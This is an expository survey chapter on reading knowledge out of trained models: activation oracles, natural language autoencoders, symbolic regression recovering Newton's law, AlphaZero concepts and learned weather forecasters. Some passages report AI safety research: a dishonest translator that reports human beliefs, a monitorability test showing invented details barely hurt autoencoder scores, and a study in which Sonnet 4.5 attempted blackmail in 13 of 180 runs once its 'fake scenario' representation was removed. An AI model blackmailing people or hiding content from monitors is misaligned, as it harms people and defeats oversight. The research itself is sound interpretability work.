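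Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to favour the honest translator, such as preferring simpler translators or ones that need less computation, and described cases where each could fail. For example, a preference for simplicity might favour the wrong translator if human beliefs are easier to describe than the AI's knowledge. They showed that a perfect score in training doesn't rule out the wrong translator, but not that training will usually produce it. The same worry applies to any AI trained to report its beliefs, including Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI.

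### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained translators that answer questions about activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a copy of the model it examines, with a small set of extra weights that training can adjust. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The researchers run the original model on a text and record its activations at one layer.
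2. They give the oracle a prompt containing the layer's number, a question and a placeholder symbol for each recorded activation vector (the list of activations for one token).
3. As the oracle reads each placeholder, they add the recorded vector v to the oracle's own activations h at an early layer. They rescale v to the length of h, so that h becomes h + |h| × v/|v|.
4. They adjust the extra weights to make the correct answer more likely.

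The training set had about a million examples of three types. Some were questions about the original model's instructions, such as what tone to use. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict up to twenty tokens before or after the recorded stretch of text. The researchers could get every right answer from the text or from existing labels, just as the owners of the vault rely on cases they already understand.

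Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on information that wasn't in any text. In one test, twenty copies of a model had each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. The researchers warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly and usually gives an answer even when its confidence is low.

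A translator may answer correctly by using information that isn't in the activations. Suppose someone asks for the capital of the country mentioned in a model's input. A translator that detects "France" in the activations can answer "Paris" from its own training, whether or not the other model encodes that fact. Millicent Li and colleagues argued in 2025 that this problem is common. They found that translators could pass popular tests without any access to the other model's activations, and that their descriptions often reflected what the translators had learned in training.

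To prevent this, Li's group invented people with favourite foods, sports and countries, and taught these facts only to the model under examination. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with 100 invented people. Given activations from a text that contained only a person's name, their oracles got about 14% of the facts right for models with published weights and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained copy of the model got about 5%. So the oracles extract some information that they didn't already have, though not much. The low scores may be partly due to the models under examination, which could answer open questions about these people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

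Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on activations from the model it will examine can make the oracle less accurate. They taught models to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained an oracle on each model. For models that gave helpful hints and had been trained only on the secret-word task, an oracle trained on the original, unaltered model recovered the word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret.

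The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was bad at reporting "leaf" in particular. A probe could still find the word in the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle but not its answer. Removing the extra weights from a few middle layers partly restored the oracle's ability to report the word. Perhaps the secret was present in almost every training example, whatever the right answer was, and the oracle learned to ignore it as background. These results come from one type of model and five words, but they are a serious problem for using oracles to find secrets, because an oracle trained on a particular model may fail to report what that model represents all the time.

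### Natural language autoencoders

In 2026 Anthropic introduced the *natural language autoencoder*, which needs no questions with known answers. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives one activation vector and writes a description of it in English. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector intended to match the original. Training adjusts both models to make the match closer, as measured by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

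This method rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that the reconstructor can use to rebuild the vector. That avoids rewarding it for saying what a person would believe, but it doesn't directly reward true statements either. The two models could in principle develop a private code, or the verbaliser could invent details that don't make the reconstruction worse.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used one published pair of models to test how much a false detail in a description affects the reconstructed vector. One description said that a user was asking about trademark compliance, and another language model changed only the word "trademark" to "copyright". Denamganaï made many such false versions and measured how much further each one moved the reconstruction from the true vector. The reconstruction from the original description was already off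 by about 22 degrees. The last column converts the average angles into approximate training scores.

| Description given to the reconstructor | Extra error | Approximate score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.927 |
| One claim changed to a false one | 0.06 degrees | 0.927 |
| Same claims, lightly reworded | 1.78 degrees | 0.915 |
| Description of a different conversation | 23.86 degrees | 0.696 |

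A false description in nearly the same words therefore scored better than a true one in different words. Training of this kind would do very little to remove a single invented detail from the verbaliser's descriptions.

The same descriptions distinguished between conversations in all 320 comparisons, with the original description matching its vector better than descriptions of other conversations did. But the original matched better than versions with one false claim only 60.2% of the time, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. A description can therefore identify an activation without reliably describing what the activation represents.

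Denamganaï's single-author draft studies one pair of models, and its comparison with false claims used only 35 conversations. The comparison also assumes the verbaliser's original description was true, and tests only claims that anyone could check by reading the conversation. Claims about what a model plans or intends, which matter more for detecting deception, might be easier or harder to get right. The conditions were otherwise favourable, though, because the reconstructor had trained with the verbaliser and the test compared its output with the true vector, which a human reader wouldn't have.

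### Checks that don't need the answer

The most obvious check on a translator is to ask it to rate its confidence. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tried this on four oracles with the secret-word task in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, and the ratings were useless. In one example, an oracle gave a rating of 100% to both a right answer and a wrong one.

Asking the same question twenty times, with some randomness in the replies, worked better. In that example, the right answer came up in 75% of the replies and the wrong one in 10%. If the investigator could list the possible answers, measuring the probability the oracle assigned to each worked better still. With a list of twenty words, this gave more correct answers on every oracle and separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other method.

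An investigator can use both methods without knowing the secret, but Torrielli and colleagues needed known secrets to measure how well they work. Agreement among an oracle's answers also shows only that the oracle is consistent. Bersia and Gaintseva found that their specialist oracles often remained confident while giving the wrong word, so asking them twenty times might just repeat the same mistake. Asking oracles with different training would be more informative. If the general oracle answers "leaf" and the specialist doesn't, the investigator knows that at least one of them is wrong, though not which.

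Another check is to give the same questions to a system that can read the text but not the activations. If that system does equally well, the translator's success isn't evidence that it read anything from the activations. Singh and colleagues explained the result of Ji-An's experiment this way, and Denamganaï says his own experiment lacks this control. The check can identify the answers for which the activations might have been needed, but it can't show that an answer is true.

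The most direct way to check a translation is to alter the activations, as researchers did with the Othello network. If a translation includes "spider", swapping it for "ant" should change the model's answer about the number of legs from 8 to 6. The translation supplies the prediction to test, so nobody has to know in advance that the model was using "spider". Gurnee and colleagues did something similar when they gave Sonnet 4.5 an invented scenario with a motive to blackmail someone. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but after the researchers removed the patterns for such words, it did so in 13 of 180. This suggests that representing the scenario as fake was part of the reason the model had not attempted blackmail.

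Altering activations works well only when people can tell what should change. In the vault, researchers could remove the part of the activations that the translator describes as "diamond present" and see whether the AI's predictions change. But the predicted camera picture would change whether the translator was describing the diamond or only the picture, so that result wouldn't tell the researchers which it was. They would need a prediction that depends on the diamond and not on the picture, such as the reading on a scale under the stand, and even that test could fail if the thief had accounted for the scale.

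## Turning learned knowledge into equations and teachable concepts

A verbaliser might describe a network's activations as "about gravity", but nobody could calculate an orbit from that description. If researchers could write what the network has learned as a short equation, readers could test it and use it like Newton's law. Researchers have done this for at least one network that learned from the motions of the planets. Chess knowledge is much harder to put into a formula, so researchers have tried to teach it to people through examples.

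### Searching for a short formula

*Symbolic regression* is an automatic search for a short formula that fits given numbers. King traces it to BACON, a program by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others that looked for constant ratios, products and differences among measured quantities. Given each planet's orbital period T and distance r from the Sun, such a search can find that T²/r³ is the same for every planet.

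Modern programs often work by trial and error:

1. A researcher supplies the data and some building blocks, such as the variables and the operations of arithmetic.
2. The program puts together many short formulas at random.
3. It adjusts the constants in each formula to fit the data as closely as possible.
4. It keeps the better formulas, makes new ones by changing or swapping their parts, and fits those too.
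5. After many rounds, it lists the best formula it has found at each length, and the researcher chooses among them.

The program can't try every possible equation. Ten building blocks can form ten billion different strings of ten symbols, and any constants in them can take any value.

Choosing from the list is difficult because longer formulas usually fit better, even when they are wrong. The table compares Kepler's law with the best-fitting quadratic formula and, as a starting point, the simplest possible guess. The data are the distances r and years T of the four inner planets, in Earth units and rounded to two decimals: Mercury (0.39, 0.24), Venus (0.72, 0.62), Earth (1, 1) and Mars (1.52, 1.88). Error is the root-mean-square difference in years, and the symbol count treats r² as r × r.

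| Formula | Symbols | Error on the four planets | Prediction for Jupiter (r = 5.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = r | 1 | 0.20 | 5.2 |
| T = r^1.5 | 3 | 0.0057 | 11.9 |
| T = 0.388r² + 0.709r − 0.095 | 11 | 0.0020 | 14.1 |

The quadratic fits the rounded data best. Rounding makes Kepler's law miss slightly, while the quadratic's three adjustable constants can fit some of the rounding error. But the quadratic is wrong about Jupiter, whose year is 11.9 Earth years, and it gives a planet at r = 0.1 a negative year.

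One way to choose between equations is to divide the reduction in error by the number of symbols added. Replacing T = r with Kepler's law reduces the error by about 0.1 per added symbol. Replacing Kepler's law with the quadratic reduces it by only 0.0005 per added symbol, so this method clearly favors Kepler's law.

This rule is useful, but the true law may not be the shortest one. If astronomers had measured Mercury's orbit too coarsely to notice the extra 43 arcseconds a century, the rule would have led them to choose Newton's theory of gravity over Einstein's.

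Sometimes several formulas are about equally long and fit the data about equally well. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, had 37 measurements related to how electric charge is spread inside the proton. It tried six kinds of formula, which all fitted with an error of about 0.012. At the far end of the test range, about three times beyond the data, their predictions ran from 0.088 to 1.02. The model couldn't tell from the data which formula was right, so it chose one that behaved sensibly. That formula predicted less accurately than the best published one.

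### Three questions about an extracted formula

The numbers in a symbolic regression don't have to come from measurements. Researchers can run a trained network on many inputs and search for a formula that fits its outputs. They can then ask three questions about the result:

- Is the formula *faithful to the network*, so that it gives the same outputs, including on new inputs?
- Is it *true of the world*?
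- Was it *extracted* from what the system held, or did the system, the search program or a researcher write something new?

Suppose a network had learned from the four inner planets and predicted a year of 14.1 Earth years for Jupiter. The quadratic would then be faithful to the network but wrong about Jupiter. A language model asked to study the network might instead print Kepler's law because it had learned the law from textbooks. Kepler's law is correct for Jupiter, but here it would be unfaithful to the network and would not have been derived from it.

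A formula used to predict what a network will do must be faithful to the network, including its mistakes, while one used to replace the network, for example in verified software, must be true even where the network is wrong.

### Newton's law from a solar-system network

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, trained a network on the motions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They used half-hourly positions and velocities from NASA's Horizons service, with the thirty years from 1980 for training and the next three years for testing.

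The network calculates each body's acceleration in four steps:

1. For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, a small neural network receives the displacement between them and one adjustable number for each body. It outputs an arrow, meaning a size and a direction.
2. One body of the pair gets this arrow and the other gets its exact opposite.
3. The program adds up all the arrows for each body.
4. It divides the total by that body's adjustable number, and the result is the predicted acceleration.

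Training adjusted the small network's weights and the number assigned to each body together until the predicted accelerations matched the data. The Sun's number stayed fixed at 1. Lemos and colleagues trained a network first because searching the data directly for formulas would have taken orders of magnitude longer.

They then took 500 examples of what the small network received and produced, and ran symbolic regression on those. The formulas could use addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, up to a complexity of 40. Among more than a hundred million candidates, the one with the best score was

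F = −G m₁m₂ **r**/r³,

where **r** is the displacement, r is its length, and m₁ and m₂ are the two bodies' numbers. Dividing **r** by r³ leaves an arrow of length 1/r², so this is Newton's law of gravitation.

The number learned for each body matched its mass relative to the Sun, with an average error of about 9.1%. The errors were larger for bodies that hardly affect the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons and so leave little evidence in the data of how strongly they pull. When the researchers replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to about 1.6%.

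The formula also predicted orbits better than the network it came from. The network's orbits drifted from the real ones after several months, while the formula with the refitted masses did as well over the three test years as Newton's law with the correct masses. This is good evidence that the formula is true of the solar system, at least to that precision. It also means that the formula doesn't describe the network perfectly, because a perfect description would have drifted in the same way.

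So the formula came only partly from the network. The network approximated the force well, and the search's preference for short formulas turned that approximation into an exact law. Lemos and colleagues point out that the law should also work for galaxies, where the network would fail because it had learned nothing about such distances. The law's wider range therefore can't have come from the network.

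### The laws of motion that were already there

The second step builds in Newton's third law, that two bodies exert equal and opposite forces on each other. The fourth builds in his second law, that force equals mass times acceleration. The researchers also assumed that forces add up and that only relative positions matter. During training they rotated the whole solar system at random so that the network wouldn't learn to favor any direction. They used logarithms of distance and also gave the search r as an input. The search couldn't have calculated r from the coordinates, because that takes a square root and it had only the four basic operations.

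These choices determined much of the result. One part of the network could only output a force, so the researchers knew where to look for a formula and what it would mean. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), which introduced the method, had already noted that parts of such a network correspond to force and to the addition of forces. No single part of Vafa and colleagues' orbit network had this role, and the force laws they recovered from its predictions were meaningless.

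The design also ruled out Kepler's approach of fitting an ellipse to past positions. Liu and colleagues found that a network given a long record of these positions does this, but Lemos and colleagues' network received only the present displacements, so it had no path to fit.

Even the masses depended on a built-in law. Suppose body 1 accelerates towards body 2 at a rate m₂g(r), where m₂ is the mass of body 2 and g(r) depends only on distance. If the network's adjustable numbers are v₁ and v₂, the forces on the two bodies are v₁m₂g(r) and v₂m₁g(r). The third law makes these equal, so

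v₁/m₁ = v₂/m₂.

The adjustable numbers must therefore be proportional to the masses. Without Newton's third law, the network could have assigned almost any number to a body and compensated by changing the force.

Another reason for caution is that Lemos and colleagues describe the data as observations, but Horizons calculates positions from equations of motion that astronomers have fitted to observations. It can supply a position for Neptune's moon Nereid every half hour for thirty years, though nobody has observed the moon that regularly. The data were therefore much cleaner than a telescope's records and already followed a published theory of gravity.

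The result is still not trivial, because the network had to learn how the force depends on distance and mass without knowing the masses. Lemos and colleagues say that the discovery was possible only because of such assumptions, and that nobody can discover a theory without making some. But they recovered one of Newton's laws by assuming two others, which is a much smaller achievement than recovering all of mechanics from astronomical observations.

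It also helped that researchers already knew the right answer. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), an earlier version of the method produced a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the distribution of mass nearby. The formula came from a detailed simulation and describes that simulation well, but whether it holds for real dark matter depends on how accurate the simulation is.

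### Looking for unknown concepts in AlphaZero

The program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts correspond closely to patterns in its network. Familiar concepts may cover only part of what such networks have learned, though. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network of grandmaster strength and recovered concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but only 50–65% from its deeper ones.

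Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already have. AlphaZero combines its network with a search through possible lines of play. For a given position, the researchers took the line that the search preferred and some lines that it rejected. They then looked for a list of numbers v, one for each activation in a layer, such that

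v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step of the lines. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations on the preferred and the rejected line, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Many lists satisfy this, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of them at zero. Each such list was a candidate concept, something that the preferred line had more of. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

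The researchers started with positions where a stronger and a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because the stronger one had presumably learned something the weaker one had not. Most of the candidate concepts were still useless, and two filters removed them.

The first filter tested whether a concept could be taught. For each candidate, the researchers collected other positions where the same inequality held. They chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely picked the same moves as the final one, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. If the concept was useful, the earlier version should improve more than it would from training on random positions. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

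The second filter tested novelty. The researchers ran many positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. In one layer, the activations for AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions and those for human games in 7,857. A candidate counted as new if directions from AlphaZero's games could consistently reproduce it more accurately than directions from human games could. This filter removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the first. About 17 of every thousand original candidates passed both.

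The second filter compares games, so a concept that experts know but rarely use could still pass it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not name or explain the concepts to them.

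| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, as most strong players would. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, so that Black would advance a pawn to attack it, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakens Black's king, so White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. If the pawn hadn't moved, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it.

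All four grandmasters improved, but there were only four puzzles per concept at each stage. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on 8, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, chance alone would produce at least 8 rises in 10 changes about 5% of the time. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, and nobody tried it without having had the lesson. The grandmasters might also have simply learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely for players who look for such moves routinely, but they call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

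The study also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. AlphaZero is stronger than any person, so its moves are usually good, but another move might have been just as good. In the study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, some grandmasters named AlphaZero's move and then chose a different one.

The scores are little evidence of whether the concepts are faithful to the network, because a list of numbers, like a probe, can pick out something that AlphaZero never uses. The preprint describes a test of faithfulness in which the researchers amplified a concept in the network's activations. The student network's improvement shows instead that the positions contain a lesson another player can use.

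It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues describe the bishop concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but they admit that it isn't obvious what its puzzles have in common. No one has written the concept down in a form readers could apply. If the lesson worked, knowledge passed from one holder to another without being published as a model, much as builders of the TEA laser learned from people who already had one working. The grandmasters may instead have formed their own ideas that happen to lead to the same moves.

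### Language models that propose laws

A language model can write a formula itself, without anyone extracting one from its activations. Huang and colleagues' September 2026 study tested this ability in fourteen models, using 118 problems from six scientific disciplines, with data and formulas from 381 papers. Each model had up to 30 turns and could run Python code to fit and compare formulas.

In the first half of the test, the model received real data and proposed a law. One score measured how well the law predicted data the model hadn't seen, with 50 for matching the best published formula and 100 for perfect prediction. Another measured *validity*, the share of scientific requirements that the law met, such as never giving a negative amount. In the second half, the data came from a simulator that ran a secretly altered version of a published law, usually with something added. The model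 had to choose its own experiments and recover the law's structure. It scored 50 for finding the published form and 100 for finding the whole hidden law.

| Model | Fit | Validity | Hidden structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 51 | 83 | 72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50 | 82 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 | 81 | 59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21 | 56 | 33 |

On average, the best models predicted about as well as the best published formulas. GPT-6 was clearly better than the others at finding hidden structure and recovered the whole law in 42% of the problems. Every model with an adjustable reasoning setting ran at medium, so those models may be able to do better.

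Fit was a poor guide to validity. When two models' laws for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting law was also the more valid one only 53.6% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. In a problem about gold nuclei, which capture neutrons much more readily at certain energies, Qwen3.7-Max proposed the best-fitting law, but it included a second capture peak, near 47 electronvolts, that isn't in the data. The law met only two of the five requirements, and its validity score fell to zero because it also broke a rule against hiding extra adjustable numbers in a law. In the proton problem, by contrast, seven models proposed laws that met every requirement but scored zero for fit, meaning their errors were at least twice those of the best published formula.

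### Remembered laws and discovered ones

A model that outputs a correct law may have found it in the data or memorized it. To estimate how often memorization could be the source, Huang and colleagues gave the fourteen models a description of each problem's variables, but no data, and asked for the formula. Every model could reproduce the same 11 of the 118 published formulas, and no model could reproduce any of another 46.

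Remembering a formula helped the models recover its published form but not the hidden additions. They found the published form 92% of the time on the 11 formulas that every model knew, compared with 61% on the 46 that none knew. They found the full law, including the additions, only 12–13% of the time in either group. For the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration, none of the fourteen models recovered the full law, but all recovered the published form and so would have received full marks on a test that counted familiar formulas as discoveries.

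The models' laws predicted better than the best published formula in 36% of the cases where none of the models could recall that formula, compared with 12% where all of them could. Some of these laws were presumably new, at least to the model, but they could still be wrong about the mechanism. GPT-5.5 used a cubic trend with yearly cycles to predict the real record of carbon dioxide in the air better than the published formula did. In the simulated version, where the hidden law was an exponential curve, it tried an exponential but then submitted a quadratic.

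That was an extreme example of a common problem. GPT-5.4-mini's best attempt at a law often fit better than the one it submitted, by 14 points on average. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, the gap was 3 or 4 points. A wrong final answer therefore doesn't show that the model never found a better one.

The test doesn't measure whether a submitted law matches how the model that wrote it makes predictions. The model fits its formula by running code, and it may not use that formula for anything afterwards. Researchers could check whether it does by asking the model to predict new measurements without running code, then comparing its predictions with the formula's.

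## Weather forecasting with both kinds of model

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies global forecasts to national weather services, runs a published model and a learned one side by side. The published model computes the weather from written equations, and the learned model is a neural network trained on past weather. Within days, their forecasts can be compared with the actual weather to see which was closer.

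### From equations to a forecast

ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), divides the atmosphere into cells about 9 kilometres across. The state includes the pressure, temperature, humidity and wind in every cell. The transition function comes from Newton's second law and the conservation of mass, energy and water. For the eastward wind u, Newton's law is roughly

du/dt = −(1/ρ)(∂p/∂x) + fv + F.

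Here ρ is the density of the air, ∂p/∂x is the change in pressure per metre eastwards, and v is the northward wind. The number f depends on latitude and measures how strongly the Earth's rotation turns moving air. F stands for friction and mixing.

If the pressure falls by 1 hectopascal (hPa), about a thousandth of normal surface pressure, over 100 kilometres to the east, and the air's density is 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, the first term is 100/(1.2 × 100,000), or about 0.0008 metres per second squared. At that rate, air at rest would reach half a metre per second in ten minutes. The computer calculates such changes for every cell, moves heat and moisture along with the wind, and repeats the process from the new state.

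Clouds and turbulence are often too small for the cells. The model therefore includes *parameterisations*, formulas that estimate the average effect of small processes from the cell's own averages. One simple scheme from the 1980s gives the share of a cell that cloud covers as

C = 1 − √((1 − H)/(1 − H₀)),

where H is the relative humidity and H₀ is the humidity at which cloud begins to form. If H₀ is 0.80, a cell at 95% humidity is half covered. For turbulence, a common approximation treats eddies as a much stronger form of diffusion, so that the heat they carry between two layers of air is proportional to the difference in temperature, after a correction for pressure.

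Modern schemes are more elaborate, but they still contain numbers that scientists have adjusted to match observations. So part of the published model is also fitted to data, though people can read that part line by line, even if nobody could follow the whole calculation.

### How a network learns the weather

Every forecast needs a starting state. ECMWF gets one by correcting its last short forecast with new observations. If the forecast gives 20°C for a place, a thermometer reads 22°C and both are equally reliable, the best estimate is 21°C. The corrected state for the whole globe is called an *analysis*. Most machine-learning forecast models train on ERA5, a record that reconstructs decades of past weather in this way, using a physics-based model with cells about 31 kilometres across.

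Pangu-Weather, a network from the Chinese company Huawei, learned from ERA5's data for 1979 to 2017. Its training repeats three steps:

1. The network receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment, as 69 numbers for each of about a million points on the globe.
2. It computes a state for 24 hours later.
3. The training program compares this with ERA5's state for that time and adjusts the weights to reduce the average error.

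The network makes a ten-day forecast by running ten times, using each output as the input for the next run. Nobody gives it an equation of motion or a formula for clouds.

Where observations are sparse, ERA5 relies heavily on its physics-based model, so a network trained on ERA5 learns partly from real weather and partly from a published model's estimates of it. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan, in *ECMWF Newsletter #183*, note that the vast majority of learned systems depend on ERA5 and the IFS's analyses for both training and starting states. Switching off the physics-based system would therefore also remove the starting states that most learned systems use each day.

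### The record at ECMWF

ECMWF's own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), became operational on 25 February 2025. ECMWF (2025) reported that day that AIFS beat physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. In early July, ECMWF added an *ensemble* version, which produces a set of forecasts that differ slightly, often in their starting states. The share of those forecasts with rain is an estimate of the chance of rain. In ECMWF's comparison with its physics-based ensemble, the AIFS ensemble was up to 25% better, but its temperature forecasts were worse at 100 hPa, about 16 kilometres up.

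ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that AIFS's medium-range errors in 2025 were 5–15% lower than those of the IFS. AIFS predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better but made the storms too weak. Its grid spacing is 31 kilometres, compared with 9 for the IFS, which may partly explain the weak storms. The same weakness appeared in forecasts of winter storm Éowyn in January 2025. According to ECMWF's slides, AIFS placed the strongest wind more accurately two days ahead, but the learned models gave a peak of 33 metres per second instead of 46.

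The first version also produced "rain pox", its developers' name for blobs of rain that appeared in forecasts far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) traced them partly to an upgrade of the IFS, which changed the soil moisture in the starting state, while AIFS was trained on the older kind of soil moisture data. Developers have since built physical constraints into the network. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that these substantially improved its rain forecasts. The ensemble now has constraints too, such as a rule that rain can't be negative.

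ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026. The new AIFS also forecasts ocean waves, and ECMWF reports that it does so with substantially more skill in the medium range than the upgraded IFS. Some AIFS forecasts got worse, especially those of temperature near the ground in the Arctic. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* shows that even there, the AIFS ensemble is generally more accurate than the upgraded IFS when both are checked against real observations.

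### Disturbing the network's atmosphere

Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, tested what Pangu-Weather had learned about how air moves, which good scores don't show. They gave the network situations unlike its training data, starting from an average atmosphere for the season, which is smoother than any real day. The network would normally change this state, so they subtracted that change at every step to hold it still. They then added one local disturbance, so any further movement had to come from that disturbance. In all four experiments the effects spread outwards at plausible speeds, although Hakim and Masanam had expected the whole globe to respond at once because nothing in training prevented that.

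The hardest test was a patch of low pressure with no wind around it, which hardly ever occurs outside the tropics. Air should start to flow straight into the low, and the Earth's rotation should then turn it until it circles the low. In the earlier example, the force from the pressure difference and the effect of the rotation balance at middle latitudes when the wind reaches about 8 metres per second and blows along the lines of equal pressure.

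| Time | Strongest wind | Direction | Depth of the low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | none | 100 m |
| 1 hour | about 5 m/s | inwards | 89 m |
| 3 hours | about 10 m/s | inwards, turning clockwise | 74 m |
| 6 hours | not given | nearly along the lines of equal pressure | 58 m |

The depth is how far the 500 hPa level has sunk below its usual height. The timing is about right, since a freely swinging pendulum at that latitude takes roughly 9 hours to make a quarter turn. When the researchers repeated the test at the equator, where the Earth's rotation has almost no such effect, the wind turned more slowly.

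In another experiment they placed weak storms in the tropical Atlantic in late summer. Those that began less than about 5 hPa below normal pressure failed to grow, while stronger ones quickly became hurricanes, in line with theory. When they removed all the water vapour, a storm that had previously grown rapidly died away. The remaining experiments, with steady heating in the tropics and a disturbance on the Pacific jet stream, produced the expected waves and winter storms.

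These results are hard to explain if Pangu-Weather only matches whole weather maps to similar ones in its memory. The evidence is limited, though, because Hakim and Masanam judged most of the results by their general pattern and didn't run the same experiments on a physics-based model. The dry storm result is also ambiguous, since a network might weaken a storm either because it holds the link between moisture and hurricanes or because it pulls any strange input back towards familiar weather.

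The IFS's equations include the Coriolis parameter, f, so a user can simulate an Earth that rotates half as fast by halving it. No known weight or set of weights in Pangu-Weather corresponds to f.

### Errors that should grow

The real atmosphere is extremely sensitive to small disturbances. In physics-based models, smaller disturbances grow faster at first, because turbulence and clouds amplify them and pass them up to larger scales. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however good the measurements. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig reported that Pangu-Weather lacks this effect. Tiny errors in its starting state grow slowly, at a rate that doesn't depend on their size.

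The difference affects estimates of how far ahead forecasts could reach. If a network's errors double every two days, making the starting error a thousand times smaller (about ten doublings) would add about 20 days of useful forecasts, and doing so again would add another 20. In a physics-based model, the second improvement would add very little.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the missing butterfly effect to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest movements. They used a well-known set of equations in which 8 slow quantities, representing large-scale weather, interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow quantities, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks of the same design trained on all the quantities at every time step had errors that grew much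 as they do in the equations, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

Pangu-Weather behaves in a similar way. It comes as four networks with steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Run by itself, the 24-hour network stays skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0, but small errors grow in roughly the right way in the 1-hour network. Part of the 1-hour network's poor performance may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each of which adds an error. It also generates more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that it has the true butterfly effect.

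They also trained networks to run the weather backwards. Running the equations backwards fails almost immediately, because friction and mixing destroy information and reversing them makes tiny errors grow very quickly. But a network trained on ERA5 reconstructed past weather with some skill up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for a forecasting network of the same design.

The learned forecasters seem to hold something closer to a rule for how large weather patterns usually develop, including the average effect of small movements, than to a compressed copy of the equations. As with the orbit networks that fitted ellipses, a model that predicts better can be further from the published law.

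### Removing the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) varied a network's training data to test whether it could forecast events outside that data. They trained 25 copies of FourCastNet, an earlier learned forecaster, in five groups of five. The first group trained on all of ERA5 from 1979 to 2015. For the second, they removed every moment at which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on a five-point scale. For the third, they removed a quarter of the data at random but kept the strong storms. For the last two, they removed strong storms from only one ocean region, the western Pacific for one group and the North Atlantic for the other.

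They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hPa. The networks trained on all the data, or on the random selection, forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though the predicted storms were somewhat too weak. Those trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storms would deepen only until the pressure approached 980 hPa. When a forecast started with a storm already stronger than any in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign of the error. All three groups were about equally good on ordinary weather, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

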